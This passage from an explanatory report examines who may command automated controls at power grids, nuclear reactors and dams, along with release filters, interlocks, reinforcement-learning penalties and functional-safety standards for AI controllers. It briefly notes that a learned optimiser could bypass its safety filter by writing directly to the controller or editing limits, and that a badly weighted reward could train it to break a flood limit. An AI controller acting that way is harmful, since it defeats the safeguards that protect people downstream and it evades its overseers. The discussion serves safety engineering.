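| Underfrequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers | Frequency falls below a set level | A few tenths of a second after reaching that level |
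| Governors raise the output of individual generators | Frequency falls | Begins within seconds |
| Automatic generation control sends new output targets to power plants | Frequency or the flow between areas drifts from its target | A new signal every 2 to 6 seconds, with the correction taking minutes |

A relay can clear a fault in a tenth of a second, while TOP-001 requires a transmission company to ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes.

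People control the fastest actions by choosing the settings in advance. For load shedding, engineers decide at what frequency the relays will act, how long they will wait and which customers will lose power. Operators decide when to reconnect those customers. Nobody can usefully supervise a relay during the event, so calling this "human on the loop" would be misleading. Automatic generation control is slow enough for an operator to watch it and suspend it if the signals look wrong.

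These systems mostly follow fixed rules. Their long use is good evidence that people can safely delegate a fast, narrow action to a machine, but much weaker evidence that they can safely delegate a choice that takes several hours and depends on a forecast, as many reservoir releases do.

### Who may touch a reactor's controls?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both nuclear plants and the people who operate their reactors. Under section 50.54(i) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, except that trainees may do so under a licensed operator's direction.

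The eCFR text defines "controls" as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the nuclear chain reaction to speed up or slow down. This definition covers control rods but not every pump or valve in the plant. Other equipment affects the reactor indirectly, and paragraph (j) of section 50.54 allows people to operate it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

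That consent requirement limits outside control of a plant's output. In automatic load following, a reactor changes its output in response to an outside signal, such as one from the grid. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, section 50.54 doesn't currently allow this.

Nuclear plants have automatic protection systems that can drop the control rods into the reactor within a few seconds, without human approval, if a measurement crosses a safety limit. NERC's definition keeps software from issuing orders because it gives that power to personnel. The ban in 50.54(i) applies to "anyone" without a licence, which refers to people, so it doesn't by itself exclude a machine. The NRC regulates automatic equipment mainly by reviewing a plant's design and significant changes to it.

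In an emergency, section 50.54(x) lets the owner depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, which are the detailed operating limits in the licence. Two conditions must hold:

- The action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. For example, if the licence reserves a water tank for one cooling system but the crew urgently needs the water for another, the senior operator on shift can authorise its use without waiting for the NRC or the company's headquarters. If the action departs from the technical specifications, the owner must notify the NRC within an hour.

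These rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a September proposal that would cover both existing and new plants. It would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff and revise the reporting of "nonemergency events", a category that, despite its name, includes the one-hour report of an emergency departure.

### What does Part 53 allow a machine to do?

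Part 53 is an alternative set of rules for future commercial reactors. The NRC (2026) announced it on March 25, and it took effect on April 29 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). In October, the agency amended it to let applicants rely more directly on earlier approvals of a reactor design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

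Part 53 treats "self-reliant-mitigation" plants differently. Their design meets the safety criteria without counting on human action to deal with an accident, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. These plants use generally licensed reactor operators instead of individually licensed ones. The owner still may not let anyone else manipulate the controls, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, which reproduces section 53.740.

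For equipment that affects the reactor indirectly, the new rule requires a licensed person to be monitoring plant conditions, but it drops the older requirement for that person's consent. This is a move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop", although neither rule uses those terms.

Part 53 permits load following if a person or system can immediately refuse any demand that might threaten safe operation or that the plant's equipment can't meet. This can be a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious limits than usual. The monitoring requirement for indirect equipment doesn't apply during load following. A computer may therefore accept outside demands to change the plant's output and also be the only safeguard that can immediately refuse them.

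The grounds for that refusal closely resemble NERC's safety and equipment exceptions. If the demand is an Operating Instruction, the company running the plant must still tell the grid operator that it can't comply, even though a machine made the decision. Its control system would need to alert someone or send the notice itself.

Section 53.740 doesn't expressly authorise remote operation. However, it requires a licensed supervisor to be "present" when workers load or rearrange fuel, and it has no such requirement for the person monitoring plant conditions. This suggests that remote monitoring could be acceptable if the rest of the plant's licence allowed it.

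The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, which covers smaller reactors, would let applicants include design features and operating programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) also proposes fewer checks on operators whose actions aren't necessary for safety. The NRC would license these operators as a class and leave their examinations to the plant owner, under an NRC-approved programme. They would not need a medical examination. At plants that depend on operators for safety, the NRC would still evaluate each one individually.

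The agency acknowledges that some of these reactors may go very long periods before anyone has to move the controls by hand. Lighter licensing makes sense if the design is safe without people, but the case for it depends heavily on the safety analysis. If that analysis missed something, the person called on to help might have little recent practice.

An executive order required a final version of Part 57 by November 23, 2026. There was no sign of one by early December, so remote and autonomous operation under Part 57 remained a proposal.

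### What have the two bodies published on AI?

The grid industry's recent publications mostly present AI as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give operators recommendations for faster, better-informed decisions. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, said in a March presentation that AI "supports human decisions".

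NERC has also issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge of new AI products and the growing complexity of the power system. White papers and presentations don't change the standards, so the definition of an Operating Instruction still applies. Researchers are testing AI agents for grid operators, but a good test result wouldn't give an agent authority to command a power plant.

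The NRC holds that its existing rules are generally sufficient. It began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted NRC data scientist Matt Dennis as calling the regulations "fairly flexible", although the agency was considering more precise requirements. In November 2026, the NRC repeated its conclusion on a page that now calls AI "super intelligence", but acknowledged that some areas may need more guidance.

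Some of the missing guidance concerns plants without people. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of rules for keeping a control room's air clean and its radiation low. If AI ran the plant autonomously, these rules might need to focus on protecting equipment instead of people. AI systems may also need additional tests before a plant starts operating.

The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* accuses the NRC of contradicting itself by calling its rules sufficient while having none specifically for AI. The two statements are compatible, since a general requirement for safe equipment also applies to AI. The criticism is stronger on practical details, because an inspector can't determine from a general requirement how many simulated accidents a learned controller must handle, or what to test again after retraining.

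The NRC's AI research offers little help with that problem. Its listed projects include planning inspections, analysing regulatory documents and classifying event reports. These are useful office tasks, but a mistake in one wouldn't directly affect the control of a reactor.

### Who may refuse or depart from the rules?

The grid's refusal clause and the nuclear emergency clause both say who may act, on what ground and whom they must tell.

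| | Refusing a grid instruction | Departing from a nuclear licence in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company that received the instruction | The plant's owner, with prior approval from a licensed senior operator |
| Ground | The action is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement | The action is immediately needed to protect the public, and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent |
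| Duty to report | Tell the body that issued the instruction | Tell the NRC within an hour if the action departs from the technical specifications |

Only the nuclear clause requires approval from a particular kind of person. NERC places the duty on a company, which could let software make the refusal as long as the company had a valid ground and reported the refusal. Similarly, the federal regulation makes a dam owner responsible for an emergency deviation without requiring a licensed individual to approve the release.

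A machine may run a self-reliant nuclear plant within its limits and reject unsafe demands, but Part 53 still requires a person's approval before the owner goes outside the licence. At these plants, a generally licensed operator can give that approval.

AI advice could still change when the senior operator may agree to break the rules. The emergency clause applies only when no adequate action within the licence is "immediately apparent", and a program that searched thousands of options might find one the crew had missed. Once the program displayed that option, the senior operator would have a weaker case for breaking the rules, but would also have to judge within minutes whether the suggestion would work.

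## How are authority rules written into a control system?

A control system can enforce a rule only after someone has turned the rule into measurements, numbers and conditions. For example, a dam's manual might require operators to raise releases gradually and not to flood the river downstream. A programmer can't use either instruction until engineers supply figures for it and the owner and the regulator agree to them.

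| Quantity at the invented dam | Value |
|---|---|
| Surface area of the lake | 10 square kilometres |
| Current level | 202.9 m |
| Level at which surcharge begins | 203.0 m |
| Inflow | 500 m³/s |
| Current release | 150 m³/s |
| Channel limit (the most the river can carry without flooding) | 300 m³/s |
| Ramp limit (the most the release may change in an hour) | 50 m³/s |

These figures can still allow mistakes. If the program runs every minute and allows a change of 50 each time, it can raise the release from 150 to 300 in three minutes and still pass its own check. The owner also has to decide who may edit the figures. An operator who can type in a new channel limit can set the rules, even if the manual gives that power to someone else.

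### Who has control of the gate?

Automatic gates usually have a selector switch that sets where commands can come from. In the local position, only the buttons beside the gate work. In the remote position, an operator in a control room sends the commands. In the automatic position, the PLC follows its program. Local normally takes precedence, because a distant computer that started the hoist could kill someone repairing it. For the same reason, a remote user shouldn't be able to change the selector.

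*Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* (Niculescu-Faida and Popescu, 2025) describes a simple authority rule at the Mărișelu reservoir in Romania, where a learned controller helps to run a gate. A selector has three positions: manual, 0 and automatic. A separate switch opens and closes the gate, but only when the selector is in manual. An operator who sees the gate opening too far must therefore turn the selector to manual before using the switch to close the gate.

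If an operator has been holding the release at 150 by hand and the program's target is 400, the gate could start moving as soon as the operator switches the selector back to automatic. Engineers avoid this by having the program start from the gate's actual position and apply the ramp limit from there.

The selector switch gives someone physical control, but not necessarily legal authority. If Seven Oaks had one, an operator could turn it to local and move the gate, but would ordinarily still need an order from Orange County.

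### What can block or limit a movement?

The simplest interlocks protect the machinery. *Electrical Equipment for Gate Hoist* (2026), a US Army Corps of Engineers model specification for buying hoists, requires an electrical interlock between the heavy switches that run the motor forwards and backwards, so that the motor can't receive both commands at once. Limit switches stop the gate at set positions, and extra switches stop it if it travels too far.

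Interlocks can also enforce a sequence. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-553* (1997) describes a PLC at Melvin Price Locks and Dam that takes over after an operator starts the process. It checks that the filling valves have closed before it opens the emptying valves. It opens the downstream gates only when the water in the lock chamber has fallen to the level of the river below.

A dam owner could use an interlock to enforce authority. The programmable logic controller could refuse any release above a set size until the office that decides releases had entered an order. The interlock would need an exception for lost communications, or it would block the operator just when the standing instructions required action.

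Limits on how far and how fast a gate may move are easy to program, but they don't necessarily protect people downstream. At Mărișelu, the gate moves at no more than 0.03 metres per second, which Niculescu-Faida and Popescu present as a safeguard against dangerous commands. In their simulation, the gate opens to a maximum of 1.5 metres, so it could open fully in 50 seconds. People on a riverbank need a limit on how quickly the flow rises. To apply that limit, the control system has to convert flow into gate opening, using a table that also accounts for the lake level.

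A limit on the size of a gate movement can't prevent a movement in the wrong direction. The published simulation code makes the lake rise when outflow exceeds inflow, when it should fall. A controller tuned on that code would open the gate to raise a low lake, and the limit would allow it. The error casts doubt on the paper's performance figures but doesn't affect its description of the switches and fallbacks.

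### What happens when a signal is lost?

A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped or slowed down. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it fails to do so on time, another controller takes over. The learned controller at Mărișelu runs on a computer separate from the PLC and normally produces a command in 4.2 milliseconds. If it takes more than 50 milliseconds, produces an invalid command or loses communication, a conventional controller with fixed settings takes over. That controller moves the gate according to the current error in the water level, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

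A timer alone can't detect a wrong command that arrives on time. The Romanian watchdog also monitors performance, but a faulty level gauge could distort both the command and the performance score.

Niculescu-Faida and Popescu place the fallback in the supervisory system above the PLC, so it couldn't reach the gate if the link between the two failed. The PLC would then need instructions of its own. The PLC at Mărișelu has a level-control routine that could fill this role.

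If the power fails, the hoist's mechanical design determines whether the gate moves. The US Army Corps of Engineers specifies a spring-operated brake that needs electricity to release. When the motor loses power, the brake grips and the gate stays where it is.

If the signal is lost during a flood, leaving the gate where it is can be dangerous. At the invented dam, the release would stay at about 150 m³/s while 500 m³/s flowed in, and the lake would enter surcharge in about 48 minutes. Under a rule like the old one at Altus, the PLC would instead match the release to the inflow, which would protect the dam but exceed the channel limit by 200 m³/s. Closing the gate makes sense for the intake of a burst turbine pipe, but would be the worst choice for a spillway in a flood. The response to a lost signal is a release decision made in advance, so the owner and the regulator should choose it, not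 the contractor who programs the PLC.

The Corps specification warns that a long circuit between a powerhouse and an intake gate can pick up enough interference to operate falsely. The specification calls for direct current and an extra relay in such cases.

Alarms have to sound early enough for someone to respond. An alarm set at 203.0 metres would sound when the lake was already in surcharge, but one based on the predicted level could sound at 202.9 metres, most of an hour earlier. The program also needs to specify who receives the alarm and whom to call next if nobody responds.

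### How does a release filter work?

Suppose an optimiser, a program that searches for the best release, proposes 400 m³/s at the invented dam. A filter can replace the proposal with the closest release that the rules permit. In the formulas below, *p* is the proposal, *r₀* the current release, *C* the channel limit and *D* the largest change allowed in the next hour. The filter chooses the release *r* that makes the difference |*r* − *p*| as small as possible, subject to:

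L ≤ r ≤ U

Here *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest permitted releases:

L = max(0, r₀ − D) = max(0, 100) = 100

U = min(C, r₀ + D) = min(300, 200) = 200

For a single release, the answer is:

r = min(max(p, L), U) = min(max(400, 100), 200) = 200

A proposal between 100 and 200 would pass unchanged. A real filter would also include outlet capacity and any minimum flow for fish. If several dams shared the river, the filter would need to solve for all their releases together, because each release would use part of the same channel.

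The filtered release obeys both limits, but the lake keeps rising. If the release of 200 starts at once, the rise in the first hour is:

(500 − 200) × 3,600 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.108 m

The water is 0.1 metres below the surcharge level. That space holds one million cubic metres, which the net inflow of 300 m³/s will fill in about 56 minutes.

The filter protects the river only if the optimiser cannot bypass it, for example by writing directly to the PLC or editing the channel limit. The filter should also apply to an AI agent's order that a person has approved, since the person may not have noticed that the order breaks the ramp limit. Because the calculation is short, engineers may be able to prove that the code never passes a forbidden value. Even so, a dam may need a separate safety function in case the filter or its equipment fails.

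### Why isn't a penalty enough?

Many learned controllers have no such filter. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a score, called a reward, for the results. The engineers can discourage floods by subtracting points from the reward when one occurs.

Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to Bansagar Dam in India. Their reward combines irrigation, hydropower and flood damage, and they describe no fixed ceiling on releases. In their formula, damage depends on the highest lake level over 14 days, raised to the power of 170, so near the full level each extra metre increases the estimated damage by about 65 percent. The penalty is steep, but it depends on the level of the lake rather than the river, so a very large release could lower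 the lake and improve the score while flooding people downstream. Wang and colleagues list a more realistic model of downstream damage as future work.

A penalty on the river flow would help if it were large enough. Suppose training at the invented dam gives one point for each m³/s released, up to 400, and subtracts half a point for each m³/s of river flow above the channel limit. Raising the release from 300 to 400 adds 100 points and subtracts 50, so training favours breaking the limit. If the penalty is two points, the same increase adds 100 and subtracts 200, so training favours 300.

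Training improves the score across many simulated floods, so even with the larger penalty, the controller may choose a release of 400 in a situation that the simulations rarely included. With the filter in place, the release would be 200 regardless of what the controller had learned.

Penalties have the advantage that they can weigh one harm against another. A fixed channel limit forbids releases of 301 and 600 equally, although the larger one would do far more damage. Engineers can use both methods, with a penalty to train the controller to stay within the limits and a filter to stop it when it doesn't. If the filter often has to make corrections, engineers have reason to examine the controller or check whether the limits conflict.

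### Which rule yields, and who may say so?

The limits at the invented dam conflict if the filter must also keep the lake out of surcharge for the next hour, because that would require a release of at least 222 m³/s and the ramp limit allows no more than 200 m³/s.

The filter's formula still produces an answer when the rules conflict. With *L* raised to 222, min(max(*p*, *L*), *U*) gives 200, so the lake enters surcharge. If the programmer had written max(min(*p*, *U*), *L*), the answer would be 222 and the release would exceed the ramp limit. The two versions give the same answer whenever both rules can be met, so a programmer could decide which rule is broken without noticing.

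Neither answer solves the problem for long, because the inflow is larger than the river can carry. These are the main choices if the inflow stays at 500 and each release starts at once:

| Which limit yields | Release (m³/s) | Rise in the first hour | Time until surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 0.108 m | 56 minutes |
| The ramp limit | 300 | 0.072 m | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Both, to allow the optimiser's proposal | 400 | 0.036 m | 2 hours 47 minutes |
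| Both, to match the inflow | 500 | None | Never |

Waiving the ramp limit gains 27 minutes, which might be enough time to warn people or for the inflow to fall, but it also gives anyone standing in the river less time to leave. Only a release of 500 would stop the rise, and that would flood land downstream.

Reservoir software lets users rank such rules. The Corps's HEC-ResSim simulates how a reservoir operates under a plan. According to the *HEC-ResSim Reservoir System Simulation User's Manual* (Klipsch and Hurst, 2007), users divide the lake into zones and give each zone a prioritised list of rules. The program moves the simulated lake toward its target level as fast as the outlets and rules allow.

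The order of the list matters less than it appears to, because the program applies the lowest maximum release and the highest minimum release regardless of rank. In an example from the blog post *review of rule logic in hec ressim* (2016), one rule would let a dam release 1,200 cubic feet per second, but a rule lower on the list sets a maximum of 500, so the program releases 500.

When a rule that sets a minimum conflicts with one that sets a maximum, the higher-ranked rule applies. In an example from *Downstream Control Rules* (2015), a tributary brings 500 cubic feet per second into a river with a limit of 400. Under that limit the dam should release nothing, but a higher-ranked rule requires it to release at least 100, so the program releases 100 and pushes the river further over its limit.

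Rank also matters when a rule specifies an exact release. In an example from *Examination of Minimum and Specified Release Rules in HEC-ResSim* (2017), a minimum of 700 at the top of the list prevents the program from making smaller specified releases. When the 700 rule moves down the list and a minimum of 400 takes its place, the program releases a specified 550. These examples come from older versions of the software; floodmanagement.info's *HEC-ResSim* dates version 4.0 to September 2025.

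Under this logic, the invented dam's release depends heavily on where a single rule ranks. Suppose the lake has entered surcharge after an hour of releasing 200, and the inflow is 500. The ramp limit now allows 250 and the channel limit 300. The dam releases 500 if a rule requiring the release to match the inflow ranks above both limits, and 250 if it ranks below them.

RiverWare, a program for modelling river basins, gives each rule in its *Rulebased Simulation* its own number, and a smaller number means a higher priority. A rule can't replace a value that a higher-priority rule has already set. If a rule would set several values and a higher-priority rule has already set one of them, the lower-priority rule sets none.

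RiverWare's *Ruleset Overview* recommends a rule order for models used by the Corps's Southwestern Division, in which surcharge releases have the lowest priority, number 8, and fish releases have number 1. The surcharge rule runs first and makes the mandatory releases, and later rules may add water for other purposes. The priority numbers therefore don't necessarily rank the purposes by importance, and this order doesn't put fish before the safety of the dam.

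HEC-ResSim and RiverWare both let a person override the rules. In *Using release overrides in HEC-ResSim* (2016), the user replaces a calculated release of 1,100 cubic feet per second with 1,500. According to RiverWare's *Slot Priorities and Flags*, values the user types in have priority 0, and no rule can replace them during a run. RiverWare gives the same priority to the default values, usually zero, that fill fields the user has left blank. If a live control system did the same, the default value in a blank field could outrank a flood rule.

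The software can apply a ranking, but the authority for that ranking has to come from outside the software. If the invented dam came under the Corps's flood regulation and both limits were part of the approved plan, the owner would normally need approval to exceed them while the reservoir was below 203.0 metres, but in the surcharge could act to protect the dam before getting approval.

The code could reflect this by switching at 203.0 metres to another set of limits approved beforehand by the owner and the Corps. It could require a named official to enter the figure and a reason for any release outside those limits. The entry would help the owner explain the departure to the Corps the same day. The system should alert that official as soon as it predicts a conflict, because a filter that holds the release at 200 without an alert uses up the time available for the decision.

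### What is hard to put into code?

Vague wording is the most common difficulty. To automate the Folsom procedure, for example, a programmer would have to invent a formula for "confidence and risk". Even a numeric limit such as "50 m³/s per hour" can be read in two ways. If the gate may move to the new release at once, the hypothetical lake reaches surcharge in 56 minutes. If the gate must open steadily over the hour, the average release is lower and the lake reaches surcharge in about 51 minutes. The regulator should choose the reading, because a programmer who chooses it is setting part of the rule.

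When duties conflict, the code may rank them by accident. The recommended rule order in RiverWare combines water for the environment and water that users take from the river into one "low-flow" requirement, and meets it before supplying users who draw directly from the reservoir. River users therefore get priority over reservoir users only because their demand is grouped with environmental flows. RiverWare's guidance notes this and suggests separating the demands or reversing the rules if that priority is unwanted.

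Bad sensor data can make a correct rule produce the wrong release. The level sensor at Mărișelu can send its reading as a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes. A broken wire gives zero current, which the PLC can distinguish from the lowest valid reading. A sensor stuck at a plausible level is harder to detect, so owners often install several sensors and compare their readings.

Small errors also matter. Niculescu-Faida and Popescu simulated their controller with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. If a program at the invented dam estimated inflow from the change in lake level over an hour, a 0.07-metre error in that change would make the estimate wrong by 194 m³/s.

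Missing data can prevent a rule from being applied. By default, a RiverWare rule that needs a missing value stops without an error and the run continues, though users can set the program to halt instead. In a live controller, losing a channel limit whenever the river gauge failed would be worse than a fault that stopped the program, because the operator might not notice that the limit was gone.

No list of conditions will cover every event. A levee downstream might already have failed, so even 200 m³/s would flood a town, or a landslide might send a wave across the lake. An operator may learn of either by telephone before any sensor detects it. The selector's manual position lets the operator act on that information, provided someone can reach the switch in time and has the authority to use it.

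## What do safety standards demand of an automatic controller?

A limit programmed into a controller can fail along with the controller. If a dam's level gauge reads half a metre too low, the program, its release filter and its alarms may all treat a nearly full lake as safe. Engineers therefore add a safety function, which works separately from normal control and automatically brings the plant to a safe state. At a dam, this function might use its own sensors and controller to open the spillway gates when the water reaches a set level. Functional safety is the discipline of making such functions reliable enough for the danger they guard against.

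The main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is partly meant for industries that have no such standard of their own, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC 61511 adapts the approach for process plants such as refineries. Dam owners can apply IEC 61508 and borrow from IEC 61511. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Hydroelectric Dam and Tidal Gates* works through an IEC 61508 assessment of the flood gate controls at a hydroelectric dam.

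IEC 61511 separates normal control from the safety function so that one fault can't disable both. If they shared a level gauge, one falsely low reading could let the reservoir overfill and keep the emergency gates shut. The safety function also has to work when needed, which it didn't at Missouri's Taum Sauk reservoir in 2005.

### How reliable must the safety function be?

A safety function may wait for years before it has to act. Each occasion when it must act is a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it won't work. IEC 61508 divides this probability into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

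| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.1 to 1 |

These bands apply to functions that face no more than one demand a year. For more frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose failures of the normal control system would threaten to overtop a dam once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate of overtopping from this cause is 5 times in 100,000 years. Then:

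highest permitted probability of failure = tolerable rate ÷ demand rate

= 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The safety function may fail in at most 5 of 10,000 demands, so it must meet SIL 3.

If an operator would also notice the rising water and open the gates nine times in ten, only one threat in ten depends on the safety function, which then faces a demand once in 100 years. The highest permitted probability of failure on demand becomes 0.00005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.005, and SIL 2 is enough.

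The result depends heavily on the tolerable rate, which the standard doesn't specify, so choosing that rate is part of the power to set the rules. If the owner and the regulator accepted overtopping once in 2,000 years instead of once in 20,000, SIL 2 would be enough without any help from the operator.

### When does the operator count?

The calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which is valid only if the operator's response is independent of the fault and of the safety function. The alarm must come from a sensor and a circuit that the fault hasn't affected. The operator also needs a way to move the gate without using the failed controller, and enough time to do so. Where operators need another office's permission to move a gate, as they ordinarily do at Seven Oaks, there must also be enough time to get it.

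Even the modest assumption of nine successes in ten needs evidence. Ballard and Lewin (2004), in *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets*, describe interviews with staff who would have to open the gates by themselves if communications failed. At some dams, the staff barely understood the emergency procedures, and most had never used them, even in an exercise. Ballard and Lewin recommend certifying gate operators, retesting them every three to five years, and holding a full-scale exercise at least every three years.

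Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 also lets an owner count the normal control system as protection against an accident, but only for a risk reduction factor of at most 10, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis. The owner must therefore assume that the system fails at least one time in ten, unless it meets the standard's requirements for a safety system. The owner may count it at most twice in the same accident scenario, either as the cause and one layer of protection or as two layers, and the parts involved must be independent.

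Because the control system caused the threat in the example, a second control-system function could be credited as protection only if it ran on separate equipment. An alarm generated by the failed controller could not be credited, and neither could the response of an operator who relied on that alarm. Kenexis adds that a "hot standby", a second controller ready to take over if the first one stops, isn't redundancy, because it runs the same program on the same readings and would probably make the same mistake.

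### Can the gates meet the target?

A SIL applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the gate, so a controller certified for SIL 3 achieves little if the hoist is likely to jam.

Ballard and Lewin estimate that a well-designed and well-run standby system can be expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands. The target for a system with a safety-critical function should be one failure in 10,000. Several spillway gate systems they assessed did not meet even the first figure, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and newer gates showed the same trend as those 30 to 50 years old. Their sample consisted of installations they had been asked to assess, so it doesn't give the failure rate of gates in general.

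A gate that fails once in 100 demands can't meet the SIL 3 target of 5 failures in 10,000 demands, or even the easier target of 5 in 1,000. The operator can't make up the difference if both the operator and the safety function depend on that gate. With a threat every 10 years, the dam would overtop about once in 1,000 years, which is 20 times the tolerable rate.

A second, independent way to release water would help, but backups often share a weakness. Two channels that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000 if they were independent. Ballard and Lewin suggest assuming that about 10 percent of failures in a well-designed system have a common cause that disables both channels. The chance that both fail is then:

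(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00108

This is nearly 11 times worse than the independent figure and just misses SIL 3. On one project, duplicate power cables ran side by side, where one fire could have destroyed both. On another, the main and alternative motors used the same type of gearbox, and 4 of 14 gates had gearboxes so degraded that staff had reserved those gates for emergencies.

Designers normally follow the "n−1 rule", which assumes that one gate is out of service. *Hydraulic Dam Safety from the Viewpoint of Gate and Valve Operation* (Martin and Pohl) proposes treating gate failure as a random event with its own probability. Designers can then include a fault that stops every gate, which the n−1 rule leaves out.

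Testing finds faults that would otherwise remain hidden until a flood. For a single channel tested at regular intervals, the average probability of failure is approximately:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If a gate develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and its owner tests it annually, the average probability that it will fail when needed is about 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.0008, provided each test would reveal the fault. A short test in calm weather may miss it, because the motor may draw much more current in a real emergency. Kalantarnia (2013), in a doctoral thesis at McGill University, reports that people overestimate the reliability of spillway gates, especially those they rarely operate.

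A spillway gate can be dangerous open or shut, so even a protective device can cause harm. If a switch meant to stop a gate from travelling too far fails in the wrong position, the gate won't move at all. Ballard and Lewin prefer duplicate switches arranged so that no single failure can trap or damage the gate. Their second choice is an emergency override.

### Why is a learned controller hard to certify?

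A conventional safety function starts with a written specification. Engineers list the hazards, write a requirement for each and check the program against those requirements. With a learned controller, training data largely replaces the specification, so engineers cannot identify the part of the model that handles a jammed gate.

If engineers add training examples to correct one risk, the new data may also change the model's response to others, so they can't verify each correction separately the way they could in ordinary software. This problem is described in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

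Conditions can also change after a model is trained. As sediment fills a reservoir, a given lake level means less stored water. A fixed program has the same problem, but an engineer can replace its storage table and see what else the change affects. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that are harder to trace.

Testing alone would require a great many floods. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function fails in fewer than 5 of 10,000 demands, engineers need about 6,000 independent tests without a failure:

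ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990

No dam has had 6,000 dangerous floods to test a controller on, and simulated floods would be valid evidence only to the extent that they resembled real ones. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 requires a disciplined development process instead of relying on such tests, but a learned model doesn't fit that process.

Another objection is that engineers don't yet know how newly developed equipment fails. For this reason, Ballard and Lewin advised in 2004 against using it for important safety functions. They included PLCs among the equipment that needed particular care when owners updated a spillway. Engineers now have decades of experience with PLCs in safety systems, so the objection can weaken, but only as people collect evidence about failures.

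### What do the new AI standards propose?

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The first is by how well engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient. A simple formula whose values engineers chose and checked could qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are insufficient, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods can reduce the risk enough.

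Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. The second scale describes what the AI does. The dam examples here are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at a dam |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions | A model decides when to open the emergency gates |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety sensors |
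| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps to write or check the safety program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the lake approaches the emergency level |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated model forecasts electricity prices for a monthly report |

For Class III technology, the example table in TR 5469 offers no adequate method at any level from A1 to C. It allows a model to keep learning during operation only at level D. These are recommendations, since a technical report doesn't impose requirements.

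Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The specification is still in development. Voting on the committee draft of the examples part closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

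The third edition of IEC 61508 would connect the two efforts. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I algorithms, and Class II algorithms if developers also meet TS 22440. For Class III, it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs the algorithm but gives no way for the algorithm itself to get one. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise SIL-rated hardware for an AI controller whose algorithm is uncertified.

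That edition isn't in force yet. Voting on its first part closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with controllability instead of failure rates. Sharma and Pursiainen list its main concerns as observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty, and verification that people or other systems can take control. At a dam, this could mean showing the operator which limit is holding back a release, handing over the gate at its actual position, and testing the handover during a simulated sensor failure. Passing this test would show that someone can take control but wouldn't establish a SIL.

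Practitioners have reason to wait for the missing rules. Kindermann (2025) wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone defending AI in a safety system today would be asked why they had taken the risk. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, added that engineers might one day have to explain why they hadn't used AI that could have prevented an accident.

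### Can certified equipment keep an AI safe?
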